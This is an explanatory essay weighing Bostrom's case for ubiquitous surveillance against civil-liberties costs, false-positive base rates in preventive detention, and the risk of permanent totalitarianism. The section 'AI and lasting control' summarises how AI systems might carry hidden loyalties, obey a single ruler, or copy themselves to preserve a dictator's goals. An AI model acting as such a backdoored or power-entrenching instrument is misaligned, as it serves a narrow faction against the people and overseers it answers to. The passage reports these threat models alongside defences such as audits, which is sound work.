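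Whether ubiquitous surveillance is acceptable depends on how much risk partial measures would leave. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will devastate civilisation with a new technology this century, with seven percentage points coming from biology and three from fields that nobody has thought to guard. Targeted controls and better defences that removed four-fifths of the biological risk would leave a total risk of 4.4 per cent. Surveillance that removed nine-tenths of the total risk would leave 1 per cent. But if surveillance also created more than a 3.4 per cent chance of an equally bad disaster, such as a lasting tyranny, the world would be safer with the targeted controls and better defences alone.

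If unforeseen dangers added 30 percentage points of risk instead of three, the partial measures would leave a risk of 31.4 per cent and surveillance would leave 3.7 per cent. Few people would then call the partial measures acceptable, and Bostrom's case would be much stronger. The disagreement depends largely on how much of the risk is unforeseen, and neither Bostrom nor his critics have a reliable estimate of that.

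## What would ubiquitous surveillance and preventive policing do to civil liberties?

Constant surveillance would take away some freedom even if it stopped every attack and no tyrant ever controlled it. People would lose privacy, and some might stop saying or reading things that are legal. Police might lock people up for crimes they had not committed. Officials might use the cameras for new purposes, and everyone would live under their power to interfere, even if they chose not to use it. A safeguard against one of these harms may not prevent another. Blurring faces, for example, protects privacy but does not help an innocent person whom the software mistakes for a bomb-maker.

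### Privacy and domination

The privacy objection is that being watched is a harm in itself, whatever the watcher does next. A phone bill that lists a call to a suicide helpline at three in the morning reveals something intimate, even if nobody heard the conversation. The tags in the High-tech Panopticon would record the conversation too. Encryption would not protect privacy because, as Bostrom pointed out, the authorities could watch everything that people typed and everything on their screens.

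One reply is that software would do nearly all the watching and no human would see most of the recordings. How much this protects privacy depends on what privacy is. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people care most about whether information flows appropriately, not simply about restricting access to it. A patient may tell a doctor about a drug habit without expecting the police to find out. On this view, a program that deletes harmless recordings before anyone hears them does much less damage than an officer who listens in. But patients might still object to having every medical consultation sent through a police computer.

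A different objection draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Bostrom's compromise of building a surveillance system and keeping it on standby would avoid most of the loss of privacy, but people would still depend on the goodwill of whoever could switch it on. Bostrom quoted Julian Sanchez's warning that compulsory home cameras would be hard to remove, even if police could activate them only with a warrant.

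In Pettit's view, a government does not dominate its citizens if they have real control over how it uses its power. Private individuals can dominate people too. In a world of easy nukes, everyone would live at the mercy of any neighbour with some glass, metal and a battery, so switching off the cameras would not be enough to make people free in Pettit's sense. His objection has more force today, when no such weapon exists and a surveillance system would mainly add to the power of the state.

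### Self-censorship

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the scale of the agency's surveillance, which gave researchers a chance to look for self-censorship. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied whether people then became less willing to read about terrorism on Wikipedia.

He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests moderate concern.

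Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19 per cent. Because an average can fail to show a decline that had already begun, Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. This method showed an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent.

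The article on Hamas distorted the result because conflicts in Gaza sent huge numbers of readers to it in November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent, and the trend changed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

Surveillance probably caused only part of this drop. Total views of English Wikipedia also fell in June 2013, by about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points for fear of surveillance to explain. Overall traffic then grew while the terrorism articles kept losing readers, which supports Penney's interpretation. But this lasting decline appears only if one leaves out the Hamas page. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, in which case some of the later fall was a return to normal.

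Other studies that Penney discusses found smaller or shorter effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms. Sören Preibusch looked at Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor, and found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly". In an experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform.

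Surveillance therefore seems to deter some lawful reading, but nobody knows how much or for how long. None of these studies tested anything like a camera around the neck. People might get used to one, or become much more careful because they could hardly ever escape it. The average effect also matters less than the effect on people with the most to lose. An official who wanted to expose a government crime could not meet a journalist in secret if both wore tags.

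### Use beyond the original purpose

Governments can also stretch a surveillance power far beyond the purpose they gave for it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. From 2006, the NSA relied on it to collect the records of nearly every call handled by certain American telephone companies, and kept them for five years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government agency, concluded in January 2014 that the programme bore "almost no resemblance" to what the law described. A secret court had approved the programme, so even judicial supervision did not keep the power within its original limits.

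Bostrom's argument supports only the suppression of acts that almost everyone opposes, but his suggestion that the High-tech Panopticon could pay for itself relies on savings from ordinary law enforcement. A government that built the system expecting those savings would be planning from the start to use it against ordinary crime.

Ubiquitous cameras would help catch murderers and rapists, but they would also make bad laws much easier to enforce. Many democracies criminalized sex between men for much of the twentieth century. Gay men could still form relationships, and eventually a movement for reform, partly because the police could not see into every bedroom.

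### Did mass surveillance stop attacks?

The oversight board also examined whether the NSA's telephone programme worked. Its members received classified briefings but found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. A group President Obama appointed to review the NSA's work reached a similar conclusion in December 2013.

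Cremer and Kemp went further in 2021, writing that there is little to no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The board's findings support this claim for telephone records. But in July 2014 the board took a more favourable view of a separate programme that intercepted the emails and calls of particular foreigners abroad. That programme selected its targets individually, so its success is not evidence for monitoring everyone.

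The failure of the telephone programme is only weak evidence about the High-tech Panopticon, because telephone records show who called whom, while a freedom tag could show someone building a bomb. But the failure is a good reason to doubt that a government will discover plots simply by collecting data on everybody, since someone who works alone may have no accomplice to call.

Cremer and Kemp also point out that the people who control surveillance are often the main source of the dangers, because they run armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states. Tags on ordinary citizens would not reveal a government's secret weapons laboratory to anyone outside that government.

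### What AI makes possible

Until recently, the cost of labour ruled out constant monitoring of everyone. If one officer could watch ten people at a time in eight-hour shifts, it would take 2.4 billion officers to watch 8 billion people around the clock. AI removes most of this obstacle because software can examine the recordings and pass only a few to humans. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes the spread of facial recognition, voice recognition and predictive policing as a major increase in states' knowledge of individuals and power over them.

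Governments now use many surveillance systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in the United Kingdom and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang. The paper notes that AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance.

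None of the six records everything that everyone does, but governments already have many of the parts they would need for a High-tech Panopticon. The hardest task may be recognising preparations for a kind of attack that nobody has ever carried out. Developers would have no real examples for training the software or measuring its accuracy, and plotters would try to look like hobbyists.

### Prison at 1 per cent

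Bostrom gave the example of "preemptive incarceration", which meant locking up anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city or worse. He presented this as an extreme measure that frightened governments might take, and did not recommend it. But he predicted that the public would strongly support such a policy after a few great cities had been ruined, even if it meant imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That ratio is close to his threshold, since one plotter among 101 prisoners is just under 1 per cent.

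Criminal law normally punishes people for something they have done, which can include attempting or preparing a crime. A person with a 1 per cent chance of becoming an attacker may have done nothing. A defender of preventive detention could compare it to quarantine, which confines people who may be infectious without blaming them. But quarantine usually ends within weeks, when it becomes clear whether someone is ill. No test can show that a person will never attack, so preventive detention might last as long as the weapon remained easy to make.

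The policy would also be hard to carry out accurately. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were a plotter, there would be 8,000 plotters. A detector that caught 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would find 7,992 plotters and miss 8, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people. Only about 0.1 per cent of the people flagged (7,992 of 8,007,984) would be plotters.

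That is only a tenth of Bostrom's threshold. A government that applied his rule correctly would not imprison anyone based on this detector alone. But officials who hear that the detector is 99.9 per cent accurate might mistakenly conclude that each suspect is 99.9 per cent likely to be guilty.

The result is so poor because innocent people outnumber plotters by about a million to one, so a tiny error rate among the innocent produces far more suspects than there are plotters. Changing the assumptions or adding a second check can make a large difference:

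| Assumptions | Innocent people flagged | Plotters found | Plotters missed | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 million | 7,992 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Ten plotters per million people | 8 million | 79,920 | 80 | 0.99% |
| False alarms for one innocent person in 10,000 | 800,000 | 7,992 | 8 | 0.99% |
| Second check, equally accurate and independent | 8,000 | 7,984 | 16 | 50% |
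| Second check that clears only 90% of the innocent | 800,000 | 7,984 | 16 | 0.99% |

An independent second check clears nearly all the innocent suspects, leaving about one innocent person for every plotter. But real checks are rarely independent. If the software flags a chemistry teacher for buying unusual materials, an inspector who visits will find those same materials. The last row of the table shows the result if the second check still finds 99.9 per cent of the plotters who reach it but clears only 90 per cent of the innocent. The probability then stays just below Bostrom's threshold.

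Each further check also wrongly clears a few more plotters. Whether 8 or 16 misses are too many depends on the weapon. Bostrom thought easy nukes might devastate civilisation only if attackers struck several hundred cities, so 8 missed plotters could kill millions of people without destroying civilisation. If a single person could release a pathogen that kills billions, even one miss might be too many. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching all 8,000 plotters, a detector could have no more than about a 1 in 800,000 chance of missing each one. A more sensitive detector would catch more plotters, but it would usually flag more innocent people too.

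The example assumes that the detector judges each person once. If it judged everyone every day and its mistakes were random, it would raise about 8 million false alarms a day, and an innocent person would have a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A short conversation with an officer might settle most of these cases, but if each officer could handle 50 a day, the work would take 160,000 officers.

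### Milder measures and lighter sentences

Instead of imprisoning suspects, a government might merely bar them from the equipment and materials they would need for an attack, as Bostrom mentioned in a note. This could work against a pathogen that requires laboratory machines, but not against a bomb made of household goods. If only people on a watchlist had to wear freedom tags, a false alarm would take away an innocent person's privacy instead of their liberty. That is a much smaller harm, though still a serious one for 8 million people.

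Bostrom also thought that better surveillance could reduce the need for harsh punishment. If a burglar has a 10 per cent chance of going to prison for five years, the average punishment is six months. If cameras made capture certain, a six-month sentence would keep that average the same, and the certainty of capture might deter more burglaries.

This is a real advantage, but lawmakers would have to shorten the sentences, and having cameras would not force them to. Lighter sentences would also do little to help people whom the police had locked up although they had committed no offence. No sentence would deter the most determined attackers.

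### Structured transparency

Bostrom's main answer to the risk of abuse is structured transparency, in which people learn only what they need to know. A sniffer dog at an airport is a simple example. The dog lets the police know whether a suitcase contains explosives without showing them the owner's clothes or letters. *Syft 0.5* (2021), which describes software for sharing data in this way, mentions five elements. For a freedom tag, they would mean roughly the following:

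- Input privacy: a computer can analyse a recording without letting its operators see or hear it.
- Output privacy: the result reveals no more about the wearer than it has to.
- Input verification: the people who receive the result can check that the recording is genuine.
- Output verification: they can also check that the approved program produced the result.
- Flow governance: fixed rules determine who can change what the system looks for, and who has to agree.

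*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) argues that such tools could let people use sensitive information for good purposes with less risk of misuse, but cautions that they are "not complete solutions in and of themselves". The tools could greatly reduce the loss of privacy for people the software never flags. But they would not make the detector more accurate, and every false alarm could still expose an innocent person's private life to an officer.

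Flow governance matters most for Pettit's objection, because anyone who could add "attending a protest" to the list of suspicious activities would control the system. Suppose five people must all agree to any change, and each would approve a bad one 10 per cent of the time. A bad change would pass once in 100,000 attempts if they judge independently, but once in ten if the same president appoints all five and they vote together. Requiring several people to agree would also slow the system in an emergency, when Bostrom thought there might be only hours to act.

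### Watching the watchers

The history of the NSA's telephone programme shows how weak oversight can be. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did not function from January 2008 until August 2012, while the NSA went on collecting records. Its chairman took office only five days before newspapers began to report Snowden's disclosures. The secret court that authorised the programme heard only the government's side and did not issue an opinion explaining its legal reasoning until August 2013.

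The board recommended that the government end the programme. A year later, the board listed that recommendation as "Not implemented", according to EFF, an American digital rights group. In June 2015, Congress passed a law to stop the bulk collection. Democratic oversight did eventually work, but only after an illegal leak, and the board could not enforce its advice. The board found no evidence of bad faith by the NSA, and it attributed breaches of the rules mainly to the programme's complexity and scale.

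Newer systems have similar problems. Sania and colleagues found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly between the two. Agencies used governments' administrative data for law enforcement or political punishment. In some cases, operators did not follow the rules for human review, which made the review meaningless. Security and military agencies often ran centralised systems without formal oversight. In fragmented systems, so many parties shared responsibility that it was hard to hold anyone to account.

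Sania and colleagues show that safeguards can fail even with a democratic government and a human reviewer. Their study cannot show how often safeguards fail, because they chose only six systems and relied on public information about technology that is often secret.

Bostrom's idea of letting 100 random citizens review each suspicious recording would make it harder for officials to abuse the system in secret. But reviewing 8 million false alarms would take 800 million viewings, and people who saw almost nothing but innocent behaviour might stop paying attention. Bostrom warned that a well-intentioned project could be subverted while it was being built, or have flaws that appeared only after a period of normal use. He added that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others that lacked its democratic safeguards.

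## Could protection against extinction produce a permanent tyranny?

Congress stopped the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records after nine years, at a time when Americans could vote, sue and read leaked documents in newspapers. A world tyranny with much better surveillance equipment might never allow such a correction. People who study existential risk count such a tyranny among the catastrophes they want to prevent. So a measure against extinction can fail by their own standards if it makes permanent tyranny likely enough.

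### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a "repressive totalitarian global regime", a stable and intolerant world government, perhaps with mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that permits only a small part of the good an advanced civilisation could achieve. He suggested that a small group might create one by controlling the first superintelligent machine and choosing its goals. He gave no separate probability for this outcome, but wrote that the class it belongs to, which also includes a takeover by a badly programmed superintelligence, appeared to have "substantial probability".

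Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Stable totalitarianism is usually an "enforced" dystopia, which some people want and impose on the rest. There could also be dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can escape, and dystopias that most people want.

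These definitions depend more on how long a regime lasts than on how cruel it is, so Bostrom did not count a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only a decade. A fairly gentle world government would count if it never ended and blocked most of what people could have achieved.

### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan's "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is the best-known account of how a totalitarian regime might last. By his count, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. He asked whether they were short-lived by nature or the world had been lucky.

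Nazi Germany fell because foreign armies destroyed it. Once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan saw every reason to think Hitler could have ruled for life if he had been more cautious abroad.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Three decades later, Mikhail Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he could not contain, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping effectively returned farming to private hands and moved towards a market economy, though the country remained a dictatorship.

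Caplan argued that these systems failed because their new leaders were unwilling to sacrifice the lives and wealth needed to preserve them, although they could have done so. He did not think poor performance explained the change, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

He thought they changed their minds mainly because freer countries existed. High officials were especially likely to see for themselves that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A totalitarian regime can keep its future leaders from losing faith by cutting itself off, as Communist Albania did. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may eventually become so weak that other countries can remove it at little risk.

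This account rests on very few cases. Caplan noted that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they effectively count as one observation. North Korea suggests that rulers can manage the dilemma for a long time. The Kim family has twice passed power from father to son since 1948, in a poor, isolated country next to a rich democracy.

### How a tyranny could last

A totalitarian world state would escape the dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to visit, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could be nearly as stable. The main danger would be that one of them might liberalise and make the others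 look bad.

New technology could help rulers with succession. In a preview of the chapter for Econlib (2005), an economics website, Caplan wrote that the great technological danger was "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". A party could use brain scans to find secret sceptics before they rose to the top, or genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think for themselves. Life extension could make succession unnecessary. Caplan thought that if Stalin and Mao had been able to stay in peak condition for ever, they would probably still be in power.

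Caplan thought better surveillance would make little difference to how long a tyranny lasted, because totalitarian states were already extremely stable without it as long as their leaders stayed committed. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to these regimes came from doubters inside the party, who kept quiet, and Caplan thought cameras would do little to expose them.

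That argument is stronger against Orwell's telescreen, a two-way television in the home, than against the High-tech Panopticon. If officials also wore freedom tags, AI could search years of their private conversations for signs of doubt. A future Gorbachev would have to hide his views from his friends and wife as well as his colleagues. Even so, if Caplan is mostly right, the global governance in Bostrom's proposal adds more to the risk of a permanent tyranny than the surveillance does.

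Caplan did not expect a world government soon, but thought one might emerge over a few centuries. The European Union had already brought long-quarrelling countries perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest. Fear could speed this up elsewhere. For example, states might set up a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job, which would end up running much of their domestic policy. In his worst case, "overblown doomsday worries" would lead people to create a world government that then turned totalitarian. He warned that "unification itself" might be the greater threat.

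Caplan supported this with the historical lesson that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. The comparison is weak for extinction, which cannot be reversed the way a poverty policy can. Caplan did accept that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil.

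### What the 5 per cent means

Caplan put the probability at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He acknowledged that any answer involved guesswork, but thought explicit numbers made disagreements clearer. He also said how his estimate would change under different conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
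|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The 0.1 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because a totalitarian world government would normally absorb the countries it ruled. If their number does not fall, there is almost certainly no such government. The substantive claim is the 25 per cent figure, which means that one world state in four would become a tyranny lasting a thousand years. Caplan did not derive this figure from data, and no world state has ever existed. Combined with his overall estimate of 5 per cent, it implies that he saw about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state within a thousand years.

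In a 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that a totalitarian world order was probably more likely than most people think, but that he had never lost sleep over the idea that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would lead to one.

### AI and lasting control

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to tackle major global problems, made a separate estimate for roughly the next century in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. It multiplied a 25 per cent chance that technology will make it possible for a regime to entrench itself, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed, which gives about 0.3 per cent.

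If Caplan's risk were spread evenly over ten centuries, it would be about 0.5 per cent per century, close to the 80,000 Hours estimate. But the agreement is weak evidence, since both estimates are guesses and 80,000 Hours describes its own as very uncertain. Even if the technology were certain to arrive, multiplying the other two numbers would give a total of only about 1.25 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent chance of success, which is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist.

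Unlike Caplan, 80,000 Hours expects AI to help a dictator deal with foreign rivals, resistance at home and succession. A large lead in AI could let one state conquer or coerce the others. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop opponents from organising, and the weapons would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A dictator could also instruct an AI system to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. The system could use error-correcting software to keep its goals from drifting, make many copies of itself and move to new hardware as the old wore out.

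*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how someone might seize power in the first place. Coups have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, and many have failed because too few were willing to take part. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could do the work of these people and so remove this check, even in an established democracy. A head of government might replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. The leaders of an AI company might build hidden loyalties into systems they sell to the army. Or a few insiders might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

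The report recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems, and setting firm rules for how governments use them. It is about how someone could seize power with AI, and a regime that did so might still fall to foreign rivals or lose control of its machines. The argument that such a regime would be permanent also assumes that AI can preserve a ruler's goals indefinitely, which nobody can test over the relevant timescale.

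### Weighing one permanent loss against another

80,000 Hours says that preventing catastrophes may require strong international institutions, but that a tyrant might capture them. It says it isn't sure how to trade off these risks. A simple model can at least show what the answer depends on.

Suppose the future is worth *V* if humanity avoids both extinction and permanent tyranny, and nothing if humanity dies out. Permanent tyranny destroys a share *d* of that value, leaving (1 − *d*)*V*. A protective measure lowers the probability of extinction by *E* and raises the probability of permanent tyranny by *T*. The probability of the good future therefore changes by *E* − *T*, and the expected value of the future changes by

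(*E* − *T*)*V* + *T*(1 − *d*)*V* = (*E* − *dT*)*V*.

A measure that lowers the risk of extinction but raises the risk of permanent tyranny helps only if the reduction in extinction risk is greater than the increase in tyranny risk multiplied by the share of the future's value that tyranny would destroy. Suppose that a surveillance system cuts the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, raises the risk of permanent tyranny by 3 points, and that tyranny would destroy 90 per cent of the future's value. Multiplying 3 points by 0.9 gives 2.7, which is more than 2, so the system reduces the expected value of the future by 0.7 per cent of what the future would be worth with neither catastrophe.

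The size of the future does not change this verdict. The system's expected loss is 70 million good lives if *V* is 10 billion, and 70 trillion if *V* is 10 quadrillion. A larger future increases the expected benefit of preventing extinction and the expected harm of tyranny in the same proportion, so the vast number of people who might one day live is not by itself a reason to favour surveillance. Its defenders also have to show that it would reduce the risk of extinction by enough to make up for the added risk of tyranny.

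The size of *V* matters when the measure also imposes a harm *c* on people alive today, such as lost privacy or wrongful imprisonment, because the measure is then worthwhile only if (*E* − *dT*)*V* is greater than *c*. If *E* is even slightly larger than *dT*, a large enough *V* will make the measure worthwhile despite almost any present harm. Someone who only maximises expected value therefore has a strong reason to avoid a permanent tyranny but much less reason to reject a temporary one.

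The size of the future also stops cancelling out if the tyranny eventually ends. If a regime destroyed all value for a thousand years and a full recovery followed, the loss would be only 0.1 per cent of the total value of a million-year future, and a smaller share of a longer one. Some of the regimes covered by Caplan's 5 per cent estimate might end like this, which would make them horrific but not existential catastrophes.

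The table shows how much extra risk of tyranny a measure could bring and still be worthwhile, if it cuts the risk of extinction by 2 points and has no other costs:

| Kind of tyranny | Share of value lost (*d*) | Largest acceptable rise in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts 1,000 years of a million-year future | 0.001 | No practical limit |
| Permanent, with half the value lost | 0.5 | 4 points |
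| Permanent, with nine-tenths lost | 0.9 | 2.2 points |
| Permanent, and as bad as extinction | 1 | 2 points |
| Permanent, and worse than extinction | 1.5 | 1.3 points |

A permanent tyranny is a serious possibility. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and quoted the speech in *1984* in which an official promises a world that will grow more merciless as it refines itself.

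### Estimating the two risks

Nobody has good estimates of *E* and *T* for the High-tech Panopticon. *E* may be much smaller than Bostrom's argument first suggests, because his vulnerable world hypothesis also covers disasters far short of extinction, and civilisation could recover from many of these. If surveillance cut the risk of any disaster the hypothesis covers by 20 percentage points, but only one in ten would have led to extinction, *E* would be 2 points. Preventing the other disasters would still be a strong reason for surveillance, but an ordinary humanitarian one. Someone who cares mainly about the far future should be especially reluctant to risk permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster from which civilisation could recover.

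*T* could be large if the protection requires a world state. Caplan's figures for a world with a single country and for one where the number of countries doesn't fall differ by 24.9 percentage points. If unification caused all of that difference and *d* were 0.9, a world state would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 22 points to be worthwhile. But some of the difference probably reflects futures in which tyrants unify the world, so the figure overstates the danger of a union that states join freely. It also doesn't apply directly to an institution that only controls weapons of mass destruction.

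A tyranny might also make other catastrophes more likely, which would reduce *E*. Caplan observed that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such states can deal well with dangers they take seriously. Stalin developed nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the overriding priority of the Soviet economy. Bostrom acknowledged in a note to his 2019 paper that leaders with powerful surveillance might be more or less prone to foolish decisions.

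The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that Bostrom's plan would probably increase existential risk overall. A state with a mandate to stop every dangerous act must stay in power to do so, which gives it a reason to hunt down dissenters. The essay suggests that at least 15 per cent of humanity might strongly resent such a state, and that executing them would meet Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. The incentive is real, but it doesn't establish that the plan would increase existential risk. A government can silence opponents without killing all of them, as the later Soviet Union did, and even killing 15 per cent of humanity would leave most people alive.

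In another note, Bostrom considered whether technology could make mass killing less risky for a ruler. A ruler who kills a large part of the population today risks a revolt and a ruined economy, but an AI police force could suppress the revolt and robots could replace the workers. He replied that the same technology would weaken the motive for killing, since the ruler would already be secure and everyone could be well off. His reply applies only to rulers who kill to protect their power or wealth. According to Caplan, the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and used most of it to remake human beings. A ruler who wants to remake people might become more dangerous once secure.

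### Would an early project forestall a worse one?

So far *T* has been positive. It would be negative if, as Bostrom suggested, a careful surveillance project begun in calm times prevented a more dangerous one from being started in a crisis. The project would then reduce the risks of both extinction and permanent tyranny, and the only remaining objections would concern its other drawbacks.

Whether he is right depends on four quantities. Let *s* be the chance that the careful project itself ends in permanent tyranny, and *c* the chance that without it a crisis would lead to a hurried project. Let *r* be the chance that a hurried project ends in permanent tyranny, and *f* the share of hurried projects that the careful one would prevent. Then, roughly,

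*T* = *s* − *f* × *c* × *r*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *s* is 2 per cent, *c* is 30 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent. If the careful project prevents every hurried one, it removes 3 percentage points of risk and adds 2, so the risk of tyranny falls by 1 point. If it prevents only half of them, it removes 1.5 points and still adds 2, so the risk rises by half a point. Bostrom's reply is therefore logically sound, but it describes only a possibility until someone estimates these numbers.

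This has some historical support. The Patriot Act shows that governments act in haste after a shock, but the Act did not end American democracy, which suggests that *r* can be low. The comparison is imperfect, because losing several cities would frighten people far more than the 2001 attacks did.

A system built early would also be exposed to misuse for longer. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that someone would capture it and establish a permanent tyranny, the total risk would be about 2 per cent after 20 years and nearly 5 per cent after 50. A government that waited for a crisis before building the system would avoid this risk until then, or altogether if the crisis never came.

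The greatest difficulty concerns *f*. A frightened government that inherited a careful system could remove its safeguards, and the early project would then have saved it years of work. The early project would prevent a reckless one only if the safeguards survived the panic that Bostrom expects to cause it. A country's careful system would also do little to stop another country from building a careless one.

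In correspondence before 2008, Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the existing system of states does. Caplan replied that major steps towards world government would happen democratically or not at all. He therefore saw no violent unification to prevent, and thought that creating a democratic world state would only make it possible for that state to decay into a totalitarian one. Bostrom had also raised the possibility that one country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought that modern communications made it highly implausible for anyone to keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

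Research on AI-enabled coups weakens Caplan's answer. If AI can speed up further research, a short lead might become decisive before rivals could catch up, even if they knew roughly how the leader had done it. The danger would then be real, but watching ordinary citizens would do little to prevent it, because the people most able to seize power with AI are those who run governments, armies and AI companies. 80,000 Hours suggests shared international institutions that monitor where developers are building advanced AI and what they intend to use it for. It also recommends research into the least intrusive designs, including which risks individual states could handle without a global authority.

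## Does a threat to humanity's survival justify suspending ordinary rules?

Comparing the risk of extinction with the risk of tyranny leaves out any rights that forbid an act regardless of the consequences. But few people who believe in such rights would follow every rule if the alternative were the end of humanity. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of when a government may break a rule that is normally absolute. He called such a situation a supreme emergency and set two conditions for it that few dangers meet.

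### Walzer's two tests

The danger must be extreme in kind. Most wars are about territory or influence, and the prospect of losing one of these is not enough, even though every country at war thinks defeat would be terrible. As Bellamy (2004) explains in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Walzer had in mind a defeat that would lead to massacre on a large scale. The danger must also be imminent, which means it is present rather than feared for the future, and so close that leaders have no other way to fight it.

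Walzer's main case was Britain in 1940. Germany had conquered France, and bombers were Britain's main means of striking back. At night they could hit a city but rarely a factory. An official study in 1941 found that only about one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Walzer thought the threat of a Nazi victory justified bombing German cities until 1942, by which time the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany had begun to lose battles. He thought the bombing was wrong after that, which is when most of the German civilians it killed died.

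Michael Walzer argued that even in 1940, the leaders who ordered the bombing violated the rights of the people they killed. He therefore thought Britain was right not to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, after the war.

Human extinction easily passes the first test, since it would be worse than the defeat of any one country. Most of the dangers in this debate have trouble with the second:

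| Danger | Extreme in kind? | Imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid that will hit the Earth in six months | Yes, if it is large enough | Yes |
| A spreading pathogen that could kill most of humanity | Yes | Yes |
| Two nuclear powers that distrust each other | Yes | Only during a crisis |
| Climate change over the next century | In the worst cases | No, because governments can still cut emissions by ordinary means |
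| A black ball that nobody has invented | Yes, if it exists | No |

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about 0.18 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. A government that treated that annual risk as an emergency would remain in a state of emergency year after year, with no way of telling when to restore the ordinary rules.

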